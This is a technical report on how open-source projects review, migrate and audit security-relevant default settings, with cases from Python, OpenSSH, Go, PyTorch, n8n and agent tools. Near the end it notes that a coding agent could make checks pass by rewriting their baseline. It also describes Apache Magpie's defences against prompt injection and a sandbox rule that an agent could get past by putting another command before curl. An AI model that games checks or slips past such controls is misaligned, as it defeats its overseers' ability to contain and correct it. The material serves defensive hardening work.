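Python developers make major decisions through Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs). An author drafts the PEP, discusses it in public and revises it. Since 2019, an elected five-person steering council has accepted or rejected PEPs, or delegated the decision to someone with the right expertise. Before that, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, had the final word. Authors must describe any incompatibility with existing code, and any security implications if there are concerns, so it is largely up to the author to notice security problems.

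PEP 476, written by Alex Gaynor in August 2014, is a good comparison with seccomp. At the time, Python's standard library encrypted HTTPS connections but did not verify the server's identity. It did not check whether a trusted authority had signed the server's certificate or whether the certificate belonged to the right site. Anyone who controlled the network between the program and the server could pose as the server and read or alter the traffic.

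Gaynor proposed checking certificates by default, both in new versions of Python and in maintenance releases of 2.7 and 3.4. Including maintenance releases was controversial because people install them expecting fixes and no surprises. Many companies had internal servers with certificates that no public authority had signed, and programs that connected to them would start failing. Gaynor replied that those connections were already insecure and that Python had merely hidden the problem. Programmers could supply their own list of trusted authorities or turn off the check for a particular connection. The proposal left out other protocols, such as those for e-mail, where invalid certificates were much more common.

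The change shipped in Python 2.7.9 on 10 December 2014, less than four months after the first draft. Kubernetes spent about two years on an option that is off by default. Python moved faster because the people deciding treated the old default as a security defect, so they gave less weight to the programs that depended on it.

The objections about internal servers were well founded. In May 2015 Nick Coghlan, Robert Kuska and Marc-André Lemburg wrote PEP 493 because the new check was discouraging organisations from upgrading Python 2.7, which also kept them from getting other fixes. Their proposal gave Linux distributors and administrators ways to upgrade first and turn on the check later. A contingency plan like Fedora's might have revealed this problem before the release, since writing one forces the author to think about who will need a way to revert the change.

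### Chromium: a security gate for features websites can see

Chromium is the open-source browser behind Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge. A developer whose change affects how websites behave must send a public message called an "intent to ship". The message links to an explanation of the feature and covers compatibility risks, the views of other browser makers and the state of the tests. Three members of a small group called the API owners must approve it before the feature can be turned on by default.

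The entry that tracks each feature includes separate checks for areas such as security, privacy and use in businesses, each with its own reviewers. A security specialist therefore looks at the feature even if neither the API owners nor the developer has noticed a problem.

A change to cookies shows the procedure applied to a fallback default. Cookies are small pieces of data that websites store in the browser, and a site can label them to specify when other sites can cause the browser to send them. Many sites set no label, and browsers used to send their cookies in nearly all cases, which made it easier for a malicious page to act in a user's name. In 2019 Chromium developers proposed treating unlabelled cookies more strictly. Chrome began the change in February 2020, rolled it back in April to avoid breaking essential websites early in the pandemic, and resumed it in July.

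The procedure covers only changes that websites can observe. The intent to ship does not apply to a change in the browser's own settings or internal permissions that affects no website. Such a change may matter just as much for security.

### What sets off a security review

| | Kubernetes | Fedora | Python | Chromium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change that contributors judge to be an enhancement | Any planned change; system-wide defaults get the fuller procedure | A change that needs broad agreement | A change that websites can observe |
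| Author's burden | Proposal, tests, readiness questionnaire | Public page with upgrade effects and contingency plan | Proposal covering incompatibilities and known security concerns | Public message, explanation, compatibility evidence |
| Approvers | SIG approvers and a separate readiness reviewer | Elected steering committee | Steering council or its delegate | Three API owners, plus specialist reviewers |
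| Minimum delay | Eleven weeks from the last approval date to release, in version 1.38 | A week of comment, then the next release | None fixed; under four months for PEP 476 | None fixed |
| Emergency route | Private fix and release for vulnerabilities | Security updates outside the change process | Private handling by a security team | Private fix and rapid update |

Chromium comes closest to requiring a security review based on the nature of the change, because every feature that enters its procedure gets one. Fedora also bases the level of scrutiny on the nature of the change, but a general engineering committee does the review.

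Kubernetes is in between. Every KEP gets a readiness review, which includes a prominent question about default behaviour. The template also prompts the author to consider how security will be reviewed and by whom, so the depth of the security review depends on the author's answer and on whether a reviewer objects. A change can skip the process entirely if nobody considers it an enhancement. The project's rough tests for what counts as an enhancement don't mention security or defaults. They include whether someone would write a blog post about the change, whether users would need retraining, and whether it would take about ten person-weeks of work.

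Suppose an agent project wants to turn approval prompts off wherever the setting is blank, a change that might take one line of code. Under Kubernetes' tests, it would probably count as something users would notice, but a contributor who saw it as a small convenience could reasonably disagree. Python's rules would rely on the author to recognise the security implications. Chromium's intent to ship wouldn't cover it, because the change wouldn't be visible to websites. Fedora's category fits best in principle, but Fedora might treat a setting inside a single application as self-contained and apply the lighter procedure.

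## How do mature projects move users to a new default?

After approving a new default, a project still has to prepare the people who rely on the old one. Most of them took no part in the discussion, and many will learn of the change only when something breaks after an upgrade. OpenSSH announces changes long in advance, Go lets each program keep an older version's defaults, PyTorch printed warnings before it changed a dangerous default, and n8n saves disruptive changes for major versions. Nearly all the changes these projects have handled this way made the software stricter, and a looser default needs different treatment.

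### OpenSSH: nineteen months' notice

Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote machines. The server proves its identity with a digital signature, and users often do the same. One of the oldest signature methods, `ssh-rsa`, depends on SHA-1, which Fedora also spent years phasing out.

The OpenSSH developer Damien Miller first warned users on 14 February 2020, when version 8.2 came out. Miller (2020) wrote in *Announce* that a "near-future release" would turn `ssh-rsa` off by default because an attack on SHA-1 now cost less than $50,000. He listed the alternatives and the OpenSSH version that introduced each one. He also gave a command, `ssh -oHostKeyAlgorithms=-ssh-rsa user@host`, that tries to connect without `ssh-rsa`, so administrators could find out long before the change which servers would fail.

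The notice period revealed two problems. The name `ssh-rsa` refers to both a type of key and a way of signing with it, and OpenSSH was deprecating only the signing method. Proulx (2020), in *Question about ssh-rsa deprecation notice*, was relieved to learn this from Colin Watson, who packages OpenSSH for Debian. In May 2020 another user, Chris Danis, pointed out that version 7.4 had a bug that would cause trouble after the change, although the release notes implied that 7.2 and later were safe. Miller (2020) replied in *The ssh-rsa deprecation, and OpenSSH 7.4* and promised to clarify future notes. The version 8.7 announcement (OpenSSH, 2021) explained that people could keep their RSA keys, and the release included a workaround for the 7.4 bug.

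For most of this time, OpenSSH had no date for turning off `ssh-rsa`. When asked for one in October 2020, Miller (2020) replied in *Future deprecation of ssh-rsa* that it depended partly on how soon operating systems picked up a feature that automatically moves clients to a server's newer keys. Miller planned to turn `ssh-rsa` off in the development code first, so that people running that code would meet any problems early. On 20 August 2021, OpenSSH announced with version 8.7 that the next release would turn it off. Version 8.8 followed on 26 September, 590 days after the first notice but only 37 days after that announcement.

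OpenSSH lists such changes under the heading "Potentially-incompatible changes", ahead of the new features. In that section, Miller (2021, *Announce*) showed how to turn `ssh-rsa` back on for a single old server while keeping the new default for every other connection, and recommended doing so only as a stopgap. The same announcement opened with a notice about the next planned change, which would affect the file-copying program `scp`.

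Most people get OpenSSH through their operating system and never see the project's announcements, so distributors add their own notices. *OpenSSH RSA SHA-1 signatures* (Gilbert, 2021) is a Gentoo Linux news item that appears only on machines with OpenSSH installed. Watson (2022) brought version 8.8 into Debian's development branch in February 2022, two years after the first warning, and referred users with connection problems to Debian's own notes.

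The long notice protected compatibility but weakened security somewhat, since OpenSSH kept accepting a signature method that its developers considered broken. They did judge the urgency of each use separately. Version 8.2 stopped accepting `ssh-rsa` signatures on certificates without notice, because an attacker has unlimited time to forge a certificate but can impersonate a server only within the short period allowed for a login.

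OpenSSH has since moved some warnings into the program. According to OpenSSH (2025), version 10.1 warns users whenever a connection's key exchange could not withstand a future quantum computer. In August 2026, OpenSSH (2026) announced more frequent releases because AI tools were finding so many security bugs, and it kept the section on incompatible changes. Faster releases give users less time to prepare for a change promised "in the next release", so a project that speeds up its releases should state its notice periods in days.

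### Go: the old default stays until someone edits a file

When a new version of the Go programming language changes behaviour that existing programs may depend on, its developers normally add a setting, called a GODEBUG setting, that restores the old behaviour. A project's `go.mod` file specifies the Go version the project is written for, and Go's build tools use that version to choose between old and new defaults.

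Go 1.25, for example, stopped accepting SHA-1 signatures in TLS 1.2, a widely used protocol for encrypted connections. The setting `tlssha1=1` allows them again. Suppose a developer whose program has the line `go 1.24` in its `go.mod` installs Go 1.25 and rebuilds the program without changing anything else.

1. The toolchain starts from the defaults of Go 1.25, which reject SHA-1.
2. It reads `go 1.24` and switches to the older behaviour, `tlssha1=1`.
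3. It looks for explicit GODEBUG lines in the project and finds none.
4. When the program starts, it checks whether the machine's GODEBUG environment variable sets another value. The variable is empty.

The program therefore still accepts SHA-1 signatures, although the developer built it with a toolchain that rejects them by default. The developer can see this by running `go list -f '{{.DefaultGODEBUG}}' my/main/package`, which prints every default that differs from the toolchain's own, including `tlssha1=1`. For most settings, the running program also keeps a counter, here `/godebug/non-default-behavior/tlssha1:events`, which goes up each time the old setting changes the program's behavior. If the counter is still at zero after a month of normal use, the developer has good evidence that the program does not need SHA-1.

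The developer can then change the line to `go 1.25` and accept all of that version's new defaults, or keep `go 1.24` and add `tlssha1=0` to get only the safer signatures. For anyone planning a stricter default, the counter is the most useful part. The Kubernetes reviewer who asked for a seccomp filter that only logs forbidden calls wanted much the same information.

Go's design proposal aimed to let people update the toolchain without changing how their programs behave. This protects compatibility, but an unmaintained project will keep its old, weaker defaults through many upgrades. Go limits this problem in two ways. According to Go's documentation, a setting introduced in a security release takes its new value in every program, whatever version the module file names. For example, a recent setting lets one web request ask for at most 200 separate pieces of a file, which prevents attackers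 from overloading a server. The developers also promise to keep old settings for only two years, or four releases, though some last longer. Go 1.22 raised the minimum TLS version for servers from 1.0 to 1.2, and Go 1.27 removed the setting that restored the old minimum.

How soon a change reaches older projects therefore depends largely on whether the developers class it as a security fix. They applied the limit on web requests to everyone at once, but treated dropping SHA-1 signatures as an ordinary change, so older projects can put it off.

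New projects can start with old defaults too. Since Go 1.26, the command that creates a module file has written the previous Go version into it, so a program created today starts one version behind on every default tied to that line, including security defaults. *Go 1.26 Changed go mod init* collects objections to the change, including that people who install the latest toolchain expect its features.

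Rails, a Ruby framework for web applications, uses the same idea. An application's configuration includes a line such as `config.load_defaults 7.1`. Upgrading Rails does not change this number, and an update command generates a file with the new defaults commented out. The developer can turn on and test them one at a time, then raise the number. For instance, starting with the 5.2 defaults, Rails protects every controller (the code that handles a request) against requests forged by other websites. An application that still uses the 5.1 defaults has this protection only if its own code enables it.

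Rails makes gradual adoption easier than Go does, because the generated file also serves as a checklist. But Rails has no general time limit on old defaults like Go's two years, and Rails 8 still accepts `5.0`. An application can therefore run on a current, fully patched version of Rails with defaults from 2016, and a scanner that checks only version numbers would not flag it.

### PyTorch: warn, then flip

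PyTorch is a library for building and running machine-learning models. People often download trained models as files from strangers. The function that opens these files, `torch.load`, used to rely by default on Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions to run any code, so opening a malicious model could give an attacker control of the computer. An optional setting, `weights_only=True`, made the function accept only the model's numbers and a short list of harmless data types.

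PyTorch 2.4, released in July 2024, began warning people whose code left the setting blank. In November, the developers changed the default in the nightly builds, which are daily test versions. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced that change in *BC-Breaking Change*. Version 2.6 brought it to everyone in January 2025, about six months after the first warning. PyTorch called it an important security improvement that would break compatibility.

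The warning appeared only where code depended on the default, so it reached the people affected much better than a release note would. The announcement then listed what would stop loading, including whole models saved as program objects and certain arrays, and recommended a tool that searches code for calls that don't set the value explicitly. But the person who sees a warning often can't act on it. Someone who runs a speech program built on PyTorch, for example, has to wait for that program's developers to update it.

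Some developers responded to the reported breakage by turning the restriction off. In *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, ahmetozer27 proposed a fix for Bark, a program that generates speech, and included PyTorch's error message, which lists two remedies. The first is to set `weights_only=False`, which, according to the message, "can result in arbitrary code execution" if the file comes from an untrusted source. The second is to keep the restriction and allow the particular data types that the file needs. The proposed Bark fix used the first remedy. vviitani-amd also used it in the language toolkit fairseq, to keep the code working as before. *python3Packages.torchsnapshot* applied it to a PyTorch add-on packaged for NixOS, a Linux distribution.

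Three cases can't show how common this was, and the old value may be reasonable in a program that opens only its own developers' files. But writing the old value into the program's code shifts responsibility from PyTorch to the program's developers. The program's users never chose the unsafe value, and later changes to PyTorch's default won't affect it. A project that tightens a default could search for such overrides some months later to learn which restrictions people found too difficult to adapt to.

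Some projects instead set the new value explicitly. In 2026, developers of ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained models, added `weights_only=True` to two scripts, according to onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*. They could not rely on the new default because anyone running the scripts with an older version of PyTorch would get the old one.

PyTorch's change put security first more clearly than the others described here. After the warning period, everyone who upgraded got the safer value unless their code set a different one. The restricted loader is still not a complete defence. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in version 2.10.0, that let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code even with `weights_only=True`.

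### n8n 2.0: everything at once

n8n is an automation tool. Its source code is public, but its licence restricts some commercial uses. People connect steps called nodes into workflows: one node might read an e-mail, another might run an AI agent, and another might execute a command on the server.

n8n follows semantic versioning, a convention under which changes likely to break existing setups wait for a new major version. It releases a minor version most weeks, but it released version 2.0 in December 2025, more than two years after version 1.0 in July 2023. When n8n announced 2.0, it said the security improvements that would have broken workflows "had to wait".

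Version 2.0 then tightened many defaults at once. It disabled the Execute Command node, which runs any command on the server, and the Local File Trigger node. It moved code written by users into separate processes called task runners and stopped that code from reading the server's environment variables, which often contain passwords. It also limited nodes that read and write files to one folder. n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* lists the settings that restore the old behaviour for the disabled nodes, the environment variables and the file folder. For task runners, it lists only a setting that turns them on early, so that administrators can test them before they upgrade.

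The 1.x versions also gained a migration report that lists what the upgrade will affect in a particular installation. n8n's *v2.0 Migration tool* describes a report that starts with a count of compatible workflows, then lists each problem with its severity, the workflows and nodes involved, and the date each workflow last ran. A "critical" label means that the workflow will fail. This is much more useful than a general list of changes, because an administrator with two hundred workflows can go straight to the six that need work.

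Only administrators of the whole installation could open the migration report, so people who had built a workflow might not know about it. russellkg, in *When does the migration report update*, complained that it still flagged workflows after they had been repaired. After the upgrade, usmanrehmani, in *Execute Command Node has removed*, asked the company to bring the node back, and another user replied that it was only disabled. The confusion is understandable because the error, according to *Cannot publish/activate workflow*, was "Unrecognized node type". Unlike PyTorch's error message, it didn't include the new default or how to change it.

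n8n seems to have learned from this. In October 2026 it let administrators e-mail the owners of affected workflows directly from the report, according to n8n's *Release notes*. It now plans one or two major versions a year, and version 3.0 became available for early access later that month.

Waiting for a major version also prolonged a security risk. From version 1.111.0, n8n offered a safer way to isolate Python code, but owners had to turn it on until it became the default in 2.0. n8n's *GHSA-62r4-hw23-cc8v* (2025), an advisory published on 24 December 2025 and rated critical, described a flaw that let anyone with permission to edit workflows escape the old isolation and run commands on the server. The flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 onward before 2.0.0, the only fixed version listed, which had been released sixteen days earlier. Owners who had kept the old default were exposed until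 they upgraded or applied a workaround. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025), those who stayed on 1.x could switch to the newer isolation or disable Python. The record showed no known attacks at that point.

Semantic versioning had kept old workflows running, as intended, but this also preserved the weak isolation. Go's exception for security releases avoids this problem, as did Python's decision to start checking certificates in a maintenance release. Both broke some working setups, which is justified when the old default lets an attacker take over the machine.

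### When the new default is looser

If a stricter default catches users unprepared, something fails and they look for the reason. That is how n8n users discovered that their Execute Command node was off. If the node had been off and n8n had turned it on for everyone, every workflow would have kept running and users would have had no reason to visit the forum.

| Mechanism | What it protects best | Cost if the new default is stricter | If the new default is looser, an owner who reads nothing |
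|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice (OpenSSH) | Informed choice, for those who read it | The old risk lasts through the notice period | Gets the looser default on upgrade |
| Declared version (Go, Rails) | Compatibility | The old risk lasts until someone edits the version | Keeps the stricter default |
| Warn, then flip (PyTorch) | Security | Programs break, and some restore the old value for good | Gets the looser default, perhaps after a warning |
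| Major version (n8n) | Compatibility between major versions | Safer defaults wait, sometimes for years | Gets the looser default at the next major upgrade |

n8n 3.0 contains a real example among many stricter defaults. Companies on its Enterprise plan can keep passwords and keys in a separate vault and let workflows fetch them. Until now a setting has controlled whether the editors and administrators of individual projects can use these external secrets. Version 3.0 removes the setting and gives them all access on upgrade. A company that wants to keep the restriction must create custom roles before it upgrades, according to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*.

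The page is clear about this consequence, but n8n lists it under "Retired capabilities" and not in the separate "Security" section, which it introduces by saying that defaults are getting stronger. An administrator who checks only the security section will miss it. The change also does more than set a new default, because companies that had deliberately used the old setting to restrict access lose that restriction too. n8n could have created the custom roles automatically wherever a restriction was in place.

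Tying defaults to a declared version works much better here. Go 1.24 turned on Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes, for programs that accept incoming connections. A program whose module file says `go 1.23` keeps it off until the developer changes the file. The security stakes are small in this example, but the same rule would hold back a more dangerous change. Because the rule preserves old behaviour whether it is weaker or stronger than the new, it is a drawback when the new default is safer, as with SHA-1 signatures, and an advantage when the new default expands access.

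An agent project can get this result without a version line. Suppose an agent shows an approval prompt before every shell command if the setting is blank, and the maintainers want new users to start with prompts off. The setup program can write `off` for new installations, while a blank setting still turns prompts on. If the maintainers have to change what a blank means, the updater can first write `on` into every existing configuration that lacks a value. Either way, existing users keep their prompts, and the project can offer them the new default in a message they can ignore.

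Under the second method, a later, stricter default would not apply to an installation where the updater has already written a value, because that value looks like the owner's own choice. PyTorch's experience also illustrates this problem. The updater should therefore record which values it wrote, so that the project can replace them when it next tightens the setting.

Maintainers have reasons to dislike this approach. Two people on the same version will see different behaviour, which makes bug reports harder to understand. Some owners will also keep answering prompts that the project now considers useless, which adds to approval fatigue. But an owner can end these inconveniences by changing one setting. An owner who misses a release note about a looser default loses a protection without knowing it, and may find out only after an attack.

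A project doesn't need to keep the old behaviour if it has replaced one protection with another that covers the same risk. In Go 1.21, the developers blocked a way of inserting data into scripts on web pages because attackers could use it to run their own code there. They allowed it again once Go's template library could make the inserted data safe, and this change applied to every program, whatever Go version its module file named. An agent project could make a similar case for dropping an approval prompt if a sandbox now contains the action, provided the sandbox is on in every installation that loses the prompt.

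## How are defaults audited, and what do standards and the law require?

A looser default doesn't break anything, so users rarely report it. Someone has to look for it in the code before a release, on the owner's machine afterwards, or from outside the project. Standards bodies recommend some of these checks, and from December 2027 European law will require secure defaults in many commercial products.

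### Checks in the repository

The simplest check is a test that fixes a default's value. It gives the program an empty configuration and fails unless the program picks the expected value. For OpenClaw's rule on prompts that nobody can answer, it might look like this:

`expect(resolveApprovals({}).askFallback).toBe("deny")`

If a developer accidentally loosens `deny`, perhaps while reorganising the code, the test fails. The test uses an empty configuration, so it covers only the fallback default. To test a new-install default, developers have to run the setup program and read the file it writes.

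These tests catch accidental changes, but a contributor who means to change a default can edit the expected value in the same pull request, as OpenClaw's developers did with a test of the tool default. The edit still gives reviewers a second sign of the change. That sign is more useful if the project keeps such tests in one place and lists that place in its code owners file, which names the people who must review changes to particular parts of a repository.

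A generated listing covers many settings at once. A script reads the configuration schema, which formally describes every setting, and writes the settings to a file in the project's repository. An automated check later regenerates the listing and fails if it differs from the stored copy. A contributor who changes a setting therefore has to commit the new listing, where reviewers can see the change on its own line even if the underlying code is spread over several files.

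OpenClaw has a check of this kind, `pnpm config:docs:check`. Anyone who changes the schema or its help text must also update the stored baseline, according to OpenClaw's *Repository Guidelines*. Under OpenClaw's release guide, if an intended change makes the check fail while maintainers are preparing a release, they should regenerate the baseline, review it, commit it and rerun the release checks.

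The guidelines also apply to coding agents that work on the project. An agent told to make all checks pass could do so by rewriting the baseline, so agents may not edit baseline files to silence a failing check without explicit approval. They also may not edit files under security-focused code owner rules unless a listed owner has asked for the change or is already reviewing it. Both rules depend on the agent following its instructions, and neither helps if the person supervising it approves the new baseline without reading it.

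The drift check can catch a changed default only if the schema declares it, and several of OpenClaw's important defaults can come from elsewhere. The setup program writes the `coding` profile, and the Docker file sets the network address to `lan`. A developer could change either one without touching the schema, and the check would still pass. The same applies to a fallback in ordinary code, such as a line that treats a blank setting as `full`.

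The instructions for the check also don't distinguish security-relevant settings from others. A new value for an approval prompt goes through the same steps as reworded help text, so the reviewer has to notice which change affects security.

### Checks on the owner's machine

A repository check can't show what a particular owner has configured. Django, a Python framework for building websites, has long had a command that checks a site's own settings. Its project generator writes settings that suit a developer's own computer, including a debug mode that shows visitors details of the code when a page fails. Before putting the site online, the developer can run `python manage.py check --deploy`, which warns if debug mode is still on, if the secret key is weak, or if browsers may send login cookies over unencrypted connections.

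Developers must remember to run the command with the `--deploy` option, and most of its security findings are warnings, which don't make the command fail by default. A team that wants warnings to stop an automated deployment has to add `--fail-level WARNING`.

OpenClaw's equivalent is `openclaw security audit`. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, it reads the configuration and file permissions and reports problems by severity. A `--deep` option also contacts the running Gateway and runs checks supplied by plugins. The audit covers, among other things:

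- a Gateway with authentication turned off;
- group chats or direct messages open to anyone, if the agent there can run commands or use files without a sandbox;
- an agent that cannot use the `write` and `edit` tools but can still run shell commands;
- sandbox settings that have no effect because the sandbox is off;
- plugins installed without a fixed version.

If an owner runs two or more agents with the default settings, the agents may be able to reach each other's conversations. The audit reports this as information, and raises it to a warning if there are signs that the agents should have different levels of trust, such as one running in a sandbox.

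The documented checks do not include a general warning that the sandbox is off, that any command may run on the host, or that approval prompts are off. An owner who runs the audit on a fresh quick-start installation could therefore get no warning about the three defaults that let the agent delete files without asking. The omission is consistent with OpenClaw's trust model, in which one trusted person gives the instructions. But the audit tests a configuration against the project's own assumptions, so it can't show when those assumptions are wrong for an owner. A clean report therefore understates the risk to an owner whose agent reads e-mail from strangers.

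The automatic repair is cautious too. With `--fix`, the command restricts open group chats to an allowlist and tightens file permissions. It doesn't disable tools, change passwords or alter how the Gateway is exposed to the network. That is reasonable, since an owner may have opened the Gateway on purpose and could lose access to a remote machine if the command closed it. But it leaves the most dangerous findings for the owner to fix.

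In OpenClaw, owners can suppress an audit finding they have accepted and record a reason. The audit then adds a notice that some findings are hidden. Owners cannot suppress this notice, and the audit's machine-readable output still lists the hidden findings. Django also lets users silence checks, but it reports only how many are silenced. An OpenClaw agent can also change the suppressions with a shell command, subject only to the ordinary approval policy. If that policy allows every command without a prompt, an auditor should read the suppressed findings too.

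### Checks from outside the project

Hardening benchmarks are lists of settings that administrators should change after installing a product. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes many of the best known, and companies such as Tenable build scanners that test machines against them. Tenable's advice to turn on seccomp in Kubernetes comes from a CIS benchmark. Because a benchmark mostly lists defaults that its writers consider too weak, it is also an outside review of a project's choices. Benchmarks take time to write, though, and an item can become outdated when a release renames or replaces a setting.

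A project or its foundation can also commission a deeper audit, paying security specialists to study the design and code for some weeks and publish a report. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, commissioned one that came out in 2019. The auditors, from Trail of Bits and Atredis Partners, criticised confusing default settings and found that seccomp, which filters system calls, was off by default. An audit can document a weak default, but the maintainers decide whether to change it, and Kubernetes still leaves seccomp off by default.

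OpenSSF Scorecard is much cheaper because it is automatic. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, develops the tool, which scores a public repository from 0 to 10 on a series of checks. These include whether people review changes before merging them and whether the project protects its main branch, has a security policy, and pins its dependencies to specific versions.

None of these checks covers the values of the software's own settings. An agent project could score 10 on all of them and still ship with every approval prompt off. Scorecard is more useful as evidence about the process for changing defaults. A low code review score may mean that one person can change a default without anyone else seeing it. The branch protection check also gives credit for requiring review by code owners, which a project could use to protect the files that hold its defaults.

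### Apache Magpie: tested settings for coding agents

The Apache Software Foundation hosts hundreds of open-source projects. Some of its maintainers use coding agents to help handle reports of vulnerabilities that are not yet public. Such a report could contain a prompt injection, and an agent with ordinary access might then leak passwords or keys. Apache Magpie, one of the foundation's projects, supplies agent settings for this work. Potiuk (2026), in *RFC-AI-0002*, describes four layers:

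- A wrapper script starts the agent without the passwords and keys that it would otherwise inherit from the user's terminal.
- A sandbox hides the home directory from the agent's shell commands, apart from listed folders. On Linux it also limits which websites they can reach.
- Permission rules stop the agent's own file tools from reading the same secrets, since the sandbox covers only shell commands.
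- An approval prompt appears before actions that other people can see, such as pushing code or commenting on an issue.

Potiuk proposed the design on 2 May 2026, and by 19 September its status was "Implemented", meaning that every layer existed in Magpie and had tests. The setup is opt-in for the foundation's projects, and Potiuk leaves open whether it should apply to the whole foundation or only to projects that handle confidential reports.

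Magpie's developers have already had to correct an early setting that required approval for every command that used `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. They assumed that a narrower rule would exempt commands that only read. But Claude Code checks its "ask" rules before its "allow" rules, so reading an issue caused a prompt just as closing one did. A sweep across thirty issue trackers could produce a hundred prompts, and Potiuk writes that the hundredth "gets the attention the first deserved". The developers now list the write commands individually and have built a separate read-only program that the agent may run without asking.

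They also changed their minds about upgrades. At first they pinned Claude Code to an exact version so that they could review changes in its behaviour. They then decided that an old version was a greater risk, because each release brings security fixes. Users now install the latest version, and the verification step fails if theirs is older than a set minimum. Magpie still pins the sandbox software and adopts new versions only after a waiting period, normally seven days.

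Installing the latest version means that Claude Code's behaviour can change before Magpie's developers have looked at it. They therefore ask users to repeat the verification after every Claude Code upgrade, to catch "the day a denial silently turns into an allow". The short form consists of three commands that the agent should be unable to use successfully:

1. `cat ~/.aws/credentials` tries to read a file of Amazon cloud passwords.
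2. `echo $AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` tries to print a key inherited from the terminal.
3. `curl https://example.com` tries to contact a website that isn't on the list.

These tests can pass even if the sandbox isn't working. On Linux, the sandbox makes a forbidden file appear not to exist, so on a machine with no Amazon password file, the first command gives the same result with or without the sandbox. The second command prints nothing if the key was never set. A better test would create a dummy file and a dummy key, confirm that an ordinary terminal can read them, and then check that the agent can't.

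The third test misses a gap that Potiuk records. The rule against `curl` checks only the first command in a line, so an agent can get past it by putting another command in front. On Linux the sandbox's network filter still blocks the connection, but the macOS setup has no such filter, so the request goes through. The verification command starts with `curl`, so on a Mac it will fail as expected without revealing the gap.

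Potiuk lists other weaknesses. Two scripts warn the user when the agent is working outside the sandbox, and both could silently fail if a Claude Code release renamed a field. The status line reads the settings files, so it can show `[sandbox]` in a session where the user has turned off the protection with a command-line option. Verification happens only if someone remembers to run it.

A separate tool, `sandbox-lint`, compares settings files with an expected baseline. Apache Magpie derives the required rules for Google's Antigravity agent from the Claude Code baseline to keep the two consistent. Magpie warns that such checks are static and that users still have to test whether the agent enforces the settings. In the `gh` mistake, for example, the settings file looked right, and only running the agent revealed the problem.

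The prescribed settings can also become looser. Potiuk's example settings list no exceptions to the sandbox for shell commands. In Apache Magpie's more recent *Secure agent setup*, `gh` normally runs outside the sandbox because it can't reach its login details inside. Write commands still need approval, and a comment in the settings file explains the exception. An administrator who copied the earlier settings would need to read that comment to know what protection they would lose by updating.

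### What the standards recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of voluntary practices for software producers. Under PW.9, the practice on defaults, producers should define a secure baseline for every setting that affects security, then implement those defaults and document each setting for administrators.

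The latest draft of the framework, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), gives more specific examples under PW.9. It suggests recording each setting's purpose, options, default value, security relevance, possible effect on operations and relationship to other settings. It also suggests storing the default configuration in a usable format and following change control practices when modifying it. OpenClaw's generated listing would be a natural place for these records. If each entry were marked as security-relevant or not, an automated check could request a security reviewer whenever a security-relevant entry changed.

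The draft also says that producers should have a design reviewed against the security requirements by someone who did not work on it, by an automated process, or by both. They should record approved exceptions and reconsider them periodically. They should also follow customers' problems to see whether a default needs changing or whether the software should warn about an insecure configuration. An agent project could use such problems to decide whether its audit command should flag a disabled sandbox.

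Version 1.2 is still a draft. NIST released it on 17 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. It planned to publish the final text by 31 March 2026, but its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final when it was updated on 13 April. The delay matters little for defaults because version 1.1 already includes both PW.9 tasks. The examples are optional in both versions, so a project can follow PW.9 without adopting any particular review procedure.

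NIST has also finished a companion document for generative AI, but its additions are about developing AI models, so an agent project that uses another company's model will find more about its own defaults in PW.9. NIST says it is considering a version of the framework for open-source software.

OpenSSF's Open Source Project Security Baseline, first released in February 2025, sets requirements for open-source projects at three maturity levels. The requirements mostly cover how a project is run. At the second level, each release must come with a log of functional and security changes, so a change to an approval default should appear there. At the highest level, someone other than the author must approve a change before it enters the main branch. A project could meet both requirements and still choose a permissive default, but people would be more likely to notice.

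In their 2023 secure-by-design guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies recommended that producers ship products with strong settings and publish a "loosening guide" that explains which settings a customer might relax and what risk follows. They noted that producers often do the reverse, shipping a product with weak settings and publishing a hardening guide for customers who want better ones.

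OpenClaw's Gateway starts closed, and the documentation explains how to open it safely, as a loosening guide would. The names of some risky settings begin with `dangerously`, and the audit reports each one that is on. For shell commands, however, the default is permissive, and owners have to read the documentation to restrict it. A loosening guide for commands would start from `ask` mode and explain what an owner gives up by moving to `full`.

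For agents, the agencies' recommendation could add to approval fatigue, and some people will copy a permissive configuration from a forum without reading any guide. Magpie's read-only program is one way to limit the fatigue, because it removes prompts only for harmless actions.

Some newer government guidance deals specifically with agents. IMDA, the Singapore regulator that warned about OpenClaw, published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access and to decide which actions need a person's approval. The framework is mainly useful to organisations deploying agents, and it does not require open-source projects to adopt any particular default. The same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on how to secure agents.

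### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers "products with digital elements" sold in the European Union, including software and devices. Where applicable, and based on a risk assessment, Annex I requires manufacturers to supply products with a secure-by-default configuration and let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product.

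Two other requirements in the annex affect how new defaults reach users. Where applicable, the product must install security updates automatically by default and give users an easy way to opt out. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from updates that change functionality. A release that combines a vulnerability fix with a looser approval default would be hard to reconcile with the second requirement, because users couldn't install the fix without the new default.

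Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents under the Act since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Most other duties, including the one on secure defaults, apply from 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

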